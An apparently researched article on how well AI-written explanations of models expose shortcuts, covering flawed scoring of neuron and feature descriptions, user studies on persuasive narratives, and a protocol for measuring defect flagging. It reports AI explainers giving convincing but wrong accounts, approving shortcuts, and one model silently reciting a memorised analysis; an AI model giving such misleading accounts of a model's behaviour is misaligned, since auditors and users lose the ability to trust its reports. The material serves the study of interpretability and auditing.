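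Fuzzing has one advantage over detection when the false story is a topic. Because the mark is on "portable", the scorer may reject it as a word that is not itself about chest infections. But this helps only if the marked word looks wrong for the topic. A mark on "cough" would look right even if the feature ignored every other symptom.

### Neurons that do not follow their descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's best descriptions on examples chosen to expose errors. Only about 1,700 of the 300,000 neurons had descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8. The average for neurons in layer 10 was 0.147, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes from Bau Lab. Huang and colleagues picked 300 of the high-scoring descriptions at random. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. They also searched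 a large collection of text for other passages that activated the neuron.

On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the examples that activated the neurons. A neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, descriptions with higher simulation scores were no more accurate on the new test (correlation −0.1).

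A second experiment tested whether the model used the neurons as their descriptions suggested. GPT-2 continues "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the values they have when the prompt mentions 2000 should change the answer to "2001". Huang and colleagues ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, concepts that cover 27% of OpenAI's descriptions. For most tasks, replacing the values of the neurons whose descriptions best matched the concept had about as much effect as doing so for neurons chosen at random. Replacing the values of neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect.

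A developer who used the descriptions to find and remove a shortcut might therefore do little better than chance. Some descriptions may still be accurate, since a neuron can track a concept that the model doesn't use at that point. Concepts may also be spread over many neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect. OpenAI warns that its high-scoring descriptions only report a correlation and could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

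A coherent description with a high score is weak evidence that a neuron has the meaning described, because both the description and the score are based largely on the neuron's strongest responses. Huang and colleagues did not sort the errors by whether they made the neuron look more sensible, so their figures measure inaccuracy, not rationalization.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's strongest responses may reveal little about its overall effect. They switched off neurons in an image classifier one at a time and recorded the change in the classifier's accuracy and confidence on each picture. On average, the 15 pictures that most activated a neuron accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 10% of pictures accounted for 31%. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals.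 A test limited to its strongest responses would give "snow and skiing" a high score but miss the neuron's effect on how the classifier handled dogs.

### Good scores for models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their trained weights with random numbers, so the randomized models could not have learned any ideas. They then applied the usual pipeline to both the original and randomized models. They trained SAEs on the models' activity, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

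The scores were often similar, especially in the larger models. The test did not pass everything, since scores fell to about chance in a control where the researchers gave each token a new random code every time it appeared. The random models lacked learned ideas, but they processed the same token consistently, so an SAE could still find a feature for the word "record" or the symbol "&". Such features are easy to describe and predict.

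A good score for one of these features can be perfectly correct. "The ampersand symbol", with a score of 1.00, tells the reader what activates the feature. The mistake would be to infer that training had taught the model something about ampersands. Other descriptions add meaning that the feature lacks. The scores below are areas under a curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| What the displayed examples have in common | Description | Fuzzing score |
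|---|---|---|
| The word "hand", mostly in "on the other hand" | Body parts or objects held in the hand, "often implying direct human action" | 0.917 |
| The name "Ethel" | An organisation, group or place where people gather | 0.937 |
| The letters "cou", as in "couple" | Polite expressions of gratitude | 0.946 |

In the first row, the clearest case, the feature was active almost entirely on one token, and the model had random weights in all its layers, so it had learned no concept of a body. But "hand" is a body part, so a scorer can accept the marked word even in "on the other hand". The negatives would rarely have other body parts marked. Sentences about elbows and feet would be hard negatives and would probably show that the description is wrong.

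The other two rows are harder to interpret because Heap and colleagues display only five examples per feature, and the explainer may have used others. In another case, the explainer described the fragment "ol" although all five displayed examples contained "unted". The displayed features are a small random sample, so they show that a false theme can get a high score but not how often it does.

An auditor cannot conclude from a description such as "body parts" alone that a model has organised its knowledge sensibly, because the same description can come from a model with no knowledge to organise. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They also measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features combined a wide spread with a high score. The random models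 had few such features, so this simple measure detected a difference that the average scores did not show.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also reconstruct a model's activity accurately without finding meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

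### Scores that do not need the description

A high score might also come from how the test presents its examples. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The usual test had 20 activating excerpts and five negatives. Most excerpts were 17 tokens long, and the feature was most active on the middle token in 91% of the activating ones. The program marked the active tokens in the activating excerpts, but in the negatives it placed the marks by a fixed procedure that almost never chose the middle token.

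A rule that ignores the description and accepts any excerpt whose middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored the same tests. Counting the marks alone gave 0.969, because the negatives had 3.6 marks on average and the activating excerpts had 1.9.

The stored tests do not record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code and had to infer which version of the code was used. An error in this reconstruction would mainly affect the positions of the marks in the negatives. If those positions had been random, the middle-token rule would have scored 0.880 and beaten the language models in only 523 of 1,001 tests, which could be chance. The counting rule does not depend on the positions.

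The scorers showed little sign of using the middle-token cue. Across 50 features, Chen found 16 examples per scorer in which the rule based on this cue gave the wrong answer, and the three scorers answered 14, 14 and 15 of them correctly. Sixteen examples are too few to rule out some influence from the cue. The scorers also tended to do better on features where the counting rule did better, and Chen leaves open whether they used the number of marks.

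OpenAI's simulation tests contain a different cue. The published files list each neuron's five most activating excerpts first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not have access to the order, so it could not have used this trick. But predicting the excerpt's true average activity for every token scored higher, at 0.288. Predictions can therefore score well by separating strongly activating excerpts from random ones, without identifying any active token. This could benefit a description that correctly names the subject of the excerpts but misses the word that activates the neuron.

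Chen's result concerns the tests and does not show that any explainer rationalizes. If a rule can score 0.979 without the description, the same score from a language model is weak evidence that the description is true. Removing the cues would fix that problem but would not expose the false description about chest infections, because a scorer could follow that description faithfully, ignore every mark and still reach 0.94 on random negatives.

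### What the proposed repairs catch

One simple check is to shuffle the descriptions among the features and score them again. For the simulation version of this check, Chen cut 64-token excerpts at random places in ordinary text, so that the strongest activity could fall anywhere. On Neuronpedia's excerpts, always predicting activity on the middle token had given a correlation of 0.732. On the new excerpts, the best fixed position gave 0.015. Two scorers still did better with the right description than with a shuffled one:

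| Scorer | Right description | Shuffled description |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, a commercial model that chooses from listed answers | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

These differences show that the scorers used the descriptions. About 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from distinguishing tokens within an excerpt, which a description of the excerpt's general subject alone could not do. For fuzzing, Chen proposes giving each negative the same pattern of marks as an activating excerpt. Any rule based only on the marks would then score 0.5 on average. Chen derived this mathematically but did not build the test.

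Shuffling the descriptions reveals when a score doesn't depend on the description, but it doesn't detect a description that is plausible but wrong. "Notes about chest infections" would score far higher than a random description such as "names of rivers", even if the feature actually responds to a shortcut. A stricter test would compare it with a description of the shortcut itself, but someone would have to think of the shortcut first.

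Using different models to write and score descriptions removes another source of misleadingly high scores. Oikarinen and Weng point out that an explainer can misunderstand a concept and still score well if the scorer misunderstands it in the same way. For example, if both models mistake laughter for applause, the description "applause" will score very well for a feature that responds to laughter. Two different models trained on similar text may still share the error. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the single label with a weighted list of concepts, fitted to the neuron's whole range of activity. When they substituted predicted activity for the real activity inside the classifier, their lists scored more than three times as high as earlier descriptions. A list can also include a shortcut alongside the expected concept.

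Intervention scoring, another method from Paulo and colleagues, tests a feature's effect on what the model writes. The subject model continues a set of prompts, once normally and once with the feature artificially changed. A scorer then estimates how probable the description is in light of each text:

score = average log p(description | text with the intervention) − average log p(description | normal text)

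If the description's log probability rises from −20 to −17, the score is 3, which means the description has become about 20 times (e³) as probable. The researchers compare interventions of equal strength because a very strong one can make the model repeat itself, which makes the intervention's effect trivially easy to describe.

With intervention scoring, features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from an SAE with random weights, and the explainer's descriptions scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Some features that looked meaningless in the ordinary tests also turned out to be interpretable. One feature with a detection score of only 0.6 made the model write words related to reputation. However, Paulo and colleagues used a random SAE on a trained model, whereas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on random models, so these results do not show that intervention scoring would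 solve the problem Heap and colleagues found.

The method could even give a high score to an explanation that replaces the shortcut with a sensible concept. A shortcut is useful to a model because it pushes the model towards the right label. Strengthening the "portable" feature might therefore make the model write about pneumonia, which would make the description "notes about chest infections" more probable. That description would match the feature's effect but not its cause. To catch the error, an auditor would also have to change the input, such as by deleting "portable" from the notes.

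Hard negatives, which are sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, address substitution most directly. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) searched for such sentences and found that they refute descriptions more effectively than the usual negatives and expose a bias towards overly broad descriptions. For the "portable" feature, this search should return notes about chest infections that lack the word, if the collection contains any. In the worked example, making such notes half of the negatives lowers the false description's score by about 0.24 and leaves the true description's score unchanged.

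When the collection has no suitable sentences, a language model can write them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* for features that seemed to represent reasoning. Such features are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text, but these solutions also contain characteristic words. The researchers inserted those words into other text to see whether the words alone would activate the features, and had a language model write counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), reports that the features can track simple patterns that merely accompany reasoning, and that artificially strengthening the features barely changed the model's results on the paper's tests.

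## Do people notice shortcuts when shown explanations?

Rationalization would do little harm if readers still noticed the shortcut. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of what readers notice. The researchers planted shortcuts in image classifiers and checked whether three kinds of explanation revealed them, first by computation and then with people. None of the explanations was a written story, so none made the shortcuts sound sensible.

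### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. The researchers planted each shortcut by altering the training images of one class. For example, they pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The other shortcuts were a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

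The researchers used a "spurious score" to measure how strongly each classifier relied on a shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that lacked it and that the classifier had assigned to another class, then calculated the fraction that the classifier reassigned to the shortcut's class. If adding a tag to 100 hand X-rays made the classifier relabel 90 of them "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.90. They called a classifier spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class.

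They then compared heatmaps from four attribution methods, using an index of visual similarity on which 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the three measures, with the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

- Known-signal detection is the similarity between a spurious classifier's heatmap for a tagged image and an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag, and it ranged from 0.65 to 0.81.
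- Cause for concern is the similarity between the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal classifier for images without the tag, where a high value means that a reader has nothing to notice, and it was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth.
- False alarm is the similarity between the two classifiers' heatmaps for tagged images, where a high value means that a sound classifier looks defective, and it ranged from 0.51 to 0.68.

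The heatmaps therefore located a tag well when the image contained one, but they also tended to highlight the tag when the classifier ignored it. *Feature salience*, a 2026 paper that includes a study of watermarks, gives a possible reason in its full title, which attributes such explanations to how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. For the blurred background, known-signal detection fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, so the heatmaps missed that shortcut even in images that had it.

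Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal a shortcut the user doesn't know about. Their cause-for-concern figures support this less clearly than the paper suggests, because by its own scale three of the four methods produced only weakly similar heatmaps for the two classifiers. But a reader can't tell from a difference between heatmaps what is wrong, and an auditor usually has no sound copy of the classifier for comparison.

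The other two kinds of explanation work only if the user thinks of the shortcut first. Concept activation measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied pictures of them, but it missed the blur. It gave false alarms less often than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the spurious and normal classifiers looked alike. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer. For a tagged X-ray, a spurious classifier's list contains more tagged images, but the user has to pick a tagged X-ray and notice what the listed images share.

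### With and without a warning

For the user study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one of them about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

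| What participants saw | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Spurious classifier, no warning | Spurious classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led participants to reject the spurious classifier. Explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop, but only to the middle of the scale. The training images also lowered the normal classifier's rating to 3, so they seem to have made people warier of any classifier.

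Only concept activation brought the rating down to 2 with a warning, and the researchers claim this success only for visible shortcuts. It may have worked better because it shows a number beside the name of the suspected shortcut, whereas readers of a heatmap must recognise the shortcut themselves.

Explanations can also make it harder for people to predict what a model will do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with a classifier trained on a biased set of husky and wolf pictures. Participants saw how it classified some pictures and then tried to predict how it would classify others. They did worse with uninformative explanations than with none.

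### How heatmaps have found shortcuts before

Heatmaps revealed that the horse classifier relied on a copyright tag, and researchers have reported many similar successes. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the investigators in such cases often already knew about or suspected the shortcut. To find a shortcut with heatmaps, a person has to look at pictures that contain it, request the heatmap for the class whose score it raises, and recognise that the model should not rely on the highlighted region.

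The horse classifier is the best counterexample, since its tag had long gone unnoticed. But experts found it, the tag was visible, and about a fifth of the horse photographs had one. At that rate, someone who opens ten random heatmaps of horse photographs has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tagged picture. If only one photograph in fifty had a tag, the chance would be 18%.

Researchers sometimes treat a method's success in finding a known shortcut as proof that it would find an unknown one. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to the recordings used to train an emotion classifier. The attributions located the coughs with an accuracy score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. The paper concludes that for a developer unaware of the coughs, the explanations "would effectively expose the problem", but it did not test this on anyone who was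 unaware of them. In the paper's example recording, a classifier trained on clean speech also gave the cough some importance, so a developer might have wrongly suspected that classifier too.

### What makes a narrative convincing

A written explanation could help by naming what a heatmap only highlights, but early studies of narrative explanations mostly measured whether readers liked them. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into short narratives called SHAPstories. Sixty-six general readers each read two stories and judged them convincing interpretations of the model's prediction in 93.2% of cases.

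These readers did not receive the SHAP values, so they could judge only whether the story sounded right, but other researchers have cited this figure as evidence of a preference for narratives over plain SHAP values. Data scientists, who did receive the values, said yes in 77.8% of cases. Five of them objected that the stories made assumptions that might be false, and one described a narrative as "postulating beyond the facts". Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a doctor may recognise flawed reasoning in an explanation that convinces a layperson.

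A second survey by Martens and colleagues shows that an explanation can convince people with little evidence behind it. The researchers took misclassified photographs and blurred one part at a time until the classifier changed its answer. In one case, the classifier had labelled a lighthouse a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the label. Participants wrote their own explanation of each error and compared it with one by GPT-4. When GPT-4 had the result of the blurring test, 75.4% of responses rated its explanation at least as convincing as the participant's own. Without the result, the share was still 66.8%. In the lighthouse case, GPT-4 without the result attributed the missile label to the lighthouse's long shape, which is a sensible reason but leaves out the cloud.

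Language models also grade explanations leniently. In *From XAI to Stories* (2026), two language models rated 660 narratives about a forecasting model's predictions. Giving the writer attributions improved only one of the rated qualities, and only slightly.

Narratives can make explanations easier to understand. In another survey by Martens and colleagues, 68 people answered questions about credit decisions. They picked the correct one-sentence summary of the reasons 83.8% of the time when shown a story and 33.8% of the time when shown a SHAP plot. A reader who has misunderstood the plot is unlikely to spot a shortcut in it, so an accurate story could help. But the survey did not test this, because it included no defective classifier.

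Readers can detect a defective model only if they react to it differently than to a sound one. If a narrative raises trust in both equally, readers will like it more but be no better at detecting defects. If it raises trust more in the defective model than in the sound one, readers will be more satisfied but worse at detecting defects.

### Arguments for wrong answers

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected ratings that show this loss of discrimination. They took 100 questions about everyday life, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and chose one right and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for every answer, and people rated the answers from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). The table compares these ratings with earlier ones that other people gave without any argument:

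| Questions | Argument shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| Social situations | For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| General knowledge | None | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| General knowledge | For the answer | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |

The arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point and lowered those of right answers. This shrank the difference between the two by more than 40%, even though the arguments contained no new evidence. The researchers suggest that ratings of right answers fell because people grow doubtful when someone argues that an obvious answer is merely plausible.

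Seventeen language models rated the same answers, and the arguments raised their average ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points. A second language model may therefore be a poor safeguard against a persuasive explainer. Showing people arguments both for and against a wrong answer worked better, and their average rating changed by less than 0.2 points.

Palta and colleagues used common-sense questions, on which anyone can form an opinion before reading the argument. An explainer that presents a shortcut as sensible also gives its reader a one-sided argument, but about a model the reader knows much less well. They did not test that case, but their results suggest that an explainer should also have to give the best reason against each feature.

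### Do narratives help people catch wrong predictions?

Recent user studies measure decisions as well as opinions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw the facts of each case and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Three quarters also read GPT-4o's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

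People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but no style of explanation significantly changed their accuracy. A follow-up analysis suggests this is because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Suppose an AI chooses between two answers and is right 70% of the time. If people follow 90% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones, they will be right 75% of the time. If explanations raise those shares to 95% and 75%, people will follow the AI in 89% of cases instead of 81%, but be right only 74% of the time.

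Two other studies found a similar gap between how people feel about explanations and what they learn from them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that the more convincing an explanation was, the worse users became at recognising wrong answers. Users also gave the highest ratings for "how the AI reached its answer" to explanations written independently of the AI's reasoning.

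The strongest contrary result comes from questions in the US law-school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only an AI's wrong answer then chose the right one 27.5% of the time, while those who also saw its explanation did so 47.5% of the time. Overall accuracy was 72.5% for people who saw explanations, 48.5% for people who saw only answers, and 60% for the AI alone. The explanations probably helped because the questions are logic puzzles, so readers can check each step against the question, whereas readers of a SHAP narrative can rarely check whether portable scanners will still predict pneumonia at another hospital.

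The electricity forecasts that Lukassen and colleagues studied are closer to that situation. The language-model judges recognised 30% of unreliable forecasts without narratives, but only 15% with them. In a separate task, a narrative about a different forecast raised the judges' confidence almost as much as the correct narrative did, so the presence of any explanation may have been enough to raise it.

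None of these studies tested whether people could find a shortcut, which may be harder than catching a wrong answer. A model that uses a shortcut is usually right on familiar data, so the reader sees a correct prediction with a sensible reason. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) similarly notes that earlier experiments with incorrect explanations measured how accurate people and AI were together, not how well people understood the model.

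### Heatmap clustering and correction in 2026

Clustering many heatmaps should make them less work to read. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy, the clustering method that revealed the horse classifier's four strategies. They trained classifiers on small image collections with strong shortcuts. In one collection, 98% of smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of unsmiling faces had a faint one. The classifier trained on it was right on 94% of the validation images, which had the same bias, but on only 51% of a balanced test set.

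The researchers then used SpRAy to separate the images by the shortcut:

| What the classifier had to recognise | Shortcut | Separation by SpRAy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | Almost perfect |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast from each hospital's equipment | Partial, in one of two versions |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | Partial |
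| Smiling | Boldness of the watermark | Poor, in one of two versions |
| Blond hair | Gender | None usable |

SpRAy put 30 of the unsmiling faces in the group with bold watermarks, but only six belonged there. The test was difficult because there were few exceptions, with just ten images in some groups. Still, the researchers already knew each shortcut. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they tried many settings and drew the boundaries by hand. They doubt that someone without their knowledge could get the same results.

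Some clusters reflected features that nobody had planted, such as a black bar across some of the tissue images. Delzer and Bender treat this as a distraction from the intended shortcut. An auditor might have considered it a discovery, but the researchers did not test whether the classifier relied on the bar.

Explanations were more useful for correcting classifiers. Methods based on them generally did better than the alternatives, and counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests. This method makes small changes to a picture until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the classifier now detects a smile only because the watermark is bolder, the altered picture goes into the training set labelled "not smiling". The method raised average accuracy for smiling faces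 from 51.3% to 79.6% in one version and from 59.4% to 86.6% in the other. It brought no improvement for one version of the tissue samples.

The teacher only has to recognise a smile and does not need to suspect the watermark. This avoids the main obstacle in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, where people had to know what to look for. But Delzer and Bender's teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data, so they did not test how well a person would do.

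## How to measure the share of real defects an explainer flags

Measuring the share of real defects an explainer flags requires testing it on models whose defects are already known. The test also needs models without defects, because an explainer that flags everything will catch every defect. Existing benchmarks supply several parts of such a test, but no published study appears to have combined them.

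### The protocol

The test has four steps:

1. Collect models with known defects, and sound models for the same tasks.
2. Alter the inputs to confirm that each defective model depends on its shortcut and that its sound counterpart does not.
3. Run the explainer on every model with a neutral prompt, and again with a prompt that asks about defects.
4. Have raters code each explanation without knowing which model it describes or which prompt produced it.

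An applause classifier that relies on laughter should be paired with an applause classifier that ignores laughter, and the explainer should receive the same clips for both. If the clips differed, the explainer could be right about each classifier just by describing the recordings.

The second step is necessary because flawed training data does not guarantee a flawed model. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tried to give classifiers blindspots, which are recognisable groups of images on which a classifier does badly, by mislabelling those groups in the training data. With real photographs, the classifiers learned all the intended blindspots in only 65 of 90 attempts. Even a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model will rely on it. In the sentence-pair data that Ravuru and Srivastava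 used, an "always" or "every" in one sentence and a "never" or "no" in the other raised the odds of the associated label tenfold, yet neither of their two classifiers relied on this pattern. An experimenter can set a threshold for reliance, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their spurious score, and drop the models that do not reach it.

For the third step, the neutral prompt might be "Explain what this classifier relies on to recognise applause." The other prompt might add "Say whether any of these features is probably a defect. There may be none." Both should state where people will use the classifier, since that affects what counts as a defect.

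The words "there may be none" are important because a prompt that asserts a defect can lead an explainer to report one that doesn't exist. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes a language model that audited the work of chains of AI agents. In defect-free episodes where no agent had reported a defect, an auditor told that there was one agreed in 62.3% of episodes with one set of agents and 83.3% with the other. When the prompt said instead that a defect might or might not exist, the auditor alleged none in 7,996 such episodes. Even with this neutral wording, it often repeated other models' mistakes, alleging a defect in 34.6% and 74.7% of episodes, respectively, when an agent had wrongly reported one. An explainer under test should therefore not receive anyone else's description of the model.

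Comparing the two prompts shows how many defects the explainer can recognise but does not flag in an ordinary explanation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) makes a related comparison, using a classifier that detects a collapsed lung on X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. One AI agent decides whether each of the classifier's internal features marks a tube or drain. Another decides whether the feature marks any cue that is not itself evidence of the disease, so it has to work out for itself that a drain is such a cue.

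An explainer's answers vary, so each prompt needs several runs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations can serve as evaluations only if their claims are reproducible, falsifiable and predictive.

An explainer may also know the answer in advance. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Claude Opus 4.1 could recite a published analysis of the GPT-2 components that researchers had asked it to explain. It never mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations still contained errors, so the problem was easy to miss. To test whether the model used the evidence, the researchers blended the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the blend, then fell substantially. The same control would work for defects, since an explainer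 that flags the same defects when the evidence is thoroughly scrambled is not using it.

For blind coding, each rater receives an explanation and the name of one feature, such as laughter, but is not told whether the model relies on it. Explanations of the counterpart model without the defect come with the same feature name. The rater records whether the explanation names that feature as a cause, what other causes it gives, and whether it describes any of these causes as reasonable or defective. A program then compares the answers with the known facts and codes the explanation as a flag, approval, substitution, omission or neutral mention. A neutral mention names the shortcut without judging it. An objection to the wrong feature, such as skin tone in a classifier skewed by gender, does not count as flagging the defect.

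*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) compares an explainer's texts with the truth and sorts the errors into three kinds. The researchers did the sorting themselves and did not test whether the errors misled readers. They also acknowledge that the three kinds may not be independent. To test this, they propose making one change to the explainer and measuring all three error rates. For example, if a new prompt reduced approval but left substitution unchanged, the two would probably have different causes.

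### From counts to rates

The codes give three rates:

flagging rate = defects flagged ÷ defective models tested

false-alarm rate = sound models flagged ÷ sound models tested

flagging rate among named shortcuts = defects flagged ÷ shortcuts correctly named

Suppose an explainer flags 60 of 100 defects and 10 of 100 sound models. Its flagging rate is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, but both are estimates. For a share p of n models, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives the 95% interval:

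[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

The flagging rate could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 69%, and the false-alarm rate from 6% to 17%. These intervals assume that the models are independent. A hundred classifiers that all rely on the same hospital tag would provide much less information than a hundred with different shortcuts.

Neither rate is the probability that a flag is right, which also depends on how common defects are. If 5% of models are defective, an audit of 1,000 models would be expected to produce these results:

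| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 flags, or 24%, are right. In a benchmark with equal numbers of defective and sound models, 86% of the same explainer's flags would be right, so the benchmark would greatly overstate how trustworthy flags are in practice. Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more defects. If the explainer caught every defect but kept its false-alarm rate of 10%, 34% of its flags would be right. If it still caught only 60% of defects but lowered its false-alarm rate to 1%, 76% would be right.

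A flag that is right 24% of the time is still worth following up if missing a defect does more than about three times as much harm as a needless check. The lack of a flag is less informative because it lowers the probability of a defect only from 5% to 2.3%.

### Defects that sound absurd and defects that sound sensible

The overall flagging rate can hide a large difference between kinds of defect. Suppose 50 of the 100 defects sound absurd, like recognising horses by a copyright tag, and the other 50 sound sensible, like recognising a collapsed lung by a chest drain. The explainer's 100 answers might divide like this:

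| Code | Absurd-sounding defects | Sensible-sounding defects |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 40 | 20 |
| Approval | 1 | 16 |
| Neutral mention | 1 | 4 |
| Substitution | 6 | 2 |
| Omission | 2 | 8 |
| Shortcut correctly named (first three rows) | 42 | 40 |

The explainer flags 80% of the absurd-sounding defects but 40% of the sensible-sounding ones. It names the shortcut almost equally often in both groups (84% and 80%). When it names the shortcut, it flags 40 of 42 absurd-sounding defects (95%) but 20 of 40 sensible-sounding ones (50%). The 95% intervals for these shares, 84–99% and 35–65%, do not overlap.

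The gap therefore comes mainly from how the explainer judges shortcuts rather than whether it notices them. If it had flagged 95% of the sensible-sounding shortcuts it named, it would have flagged 76% of that group overall, only four points below the rate for the absurd-sounding group. Giving the explainer better evidence about what the model does would fix little of the problem, but telling it more clearly what the model is for might help.

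A bias towards coherent stories should produce different errors on absurd-sounding and sensible-sounding defects. A true account of a model's reliance on a copyright tag is hard to make sensible, so an explainer that gives a sensible story has to name something else, which is substitution. The true account of the chest drain already sounds sensible, so the explainer can name the drain and approve of it. A test could miss approval almost completely if it used only absurd-sounding defects, and could miss substitution if it used only sensible-sounding ones.

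The defects may also differ in how easy they are to recognise, since a copyright tag is small and a chest drain is long. Experimenters can avoid this by planting the same shortcut in different classes. For example, laughter is equally audible in clips of applause and running water, but it sounds like a sensible cue only for applause. People who know nothing about the models could rate how sensible each pairing sounds, while experts separately decide whether it is a defect in the stated use.

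### Poor discrimination or reluctance to flag

An explainer may miss defects because it can't distinguish them from legitimate features, or because it hesitates to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as hearing faint tones, separates these causes. It assumes that every model arouses some degree of suspicion, that defective models arouse more on average, and that the explainer raises a flag when its suspicion passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe the explainer:

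d′ = z(flagging rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(flagging rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A larger d′ means better discrimination, and a d′ of 0 means no discrimination. A positive c means the explainer is biased toward not flagging.

| Flagging rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
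|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 24% | 1.55 | −0.07 |
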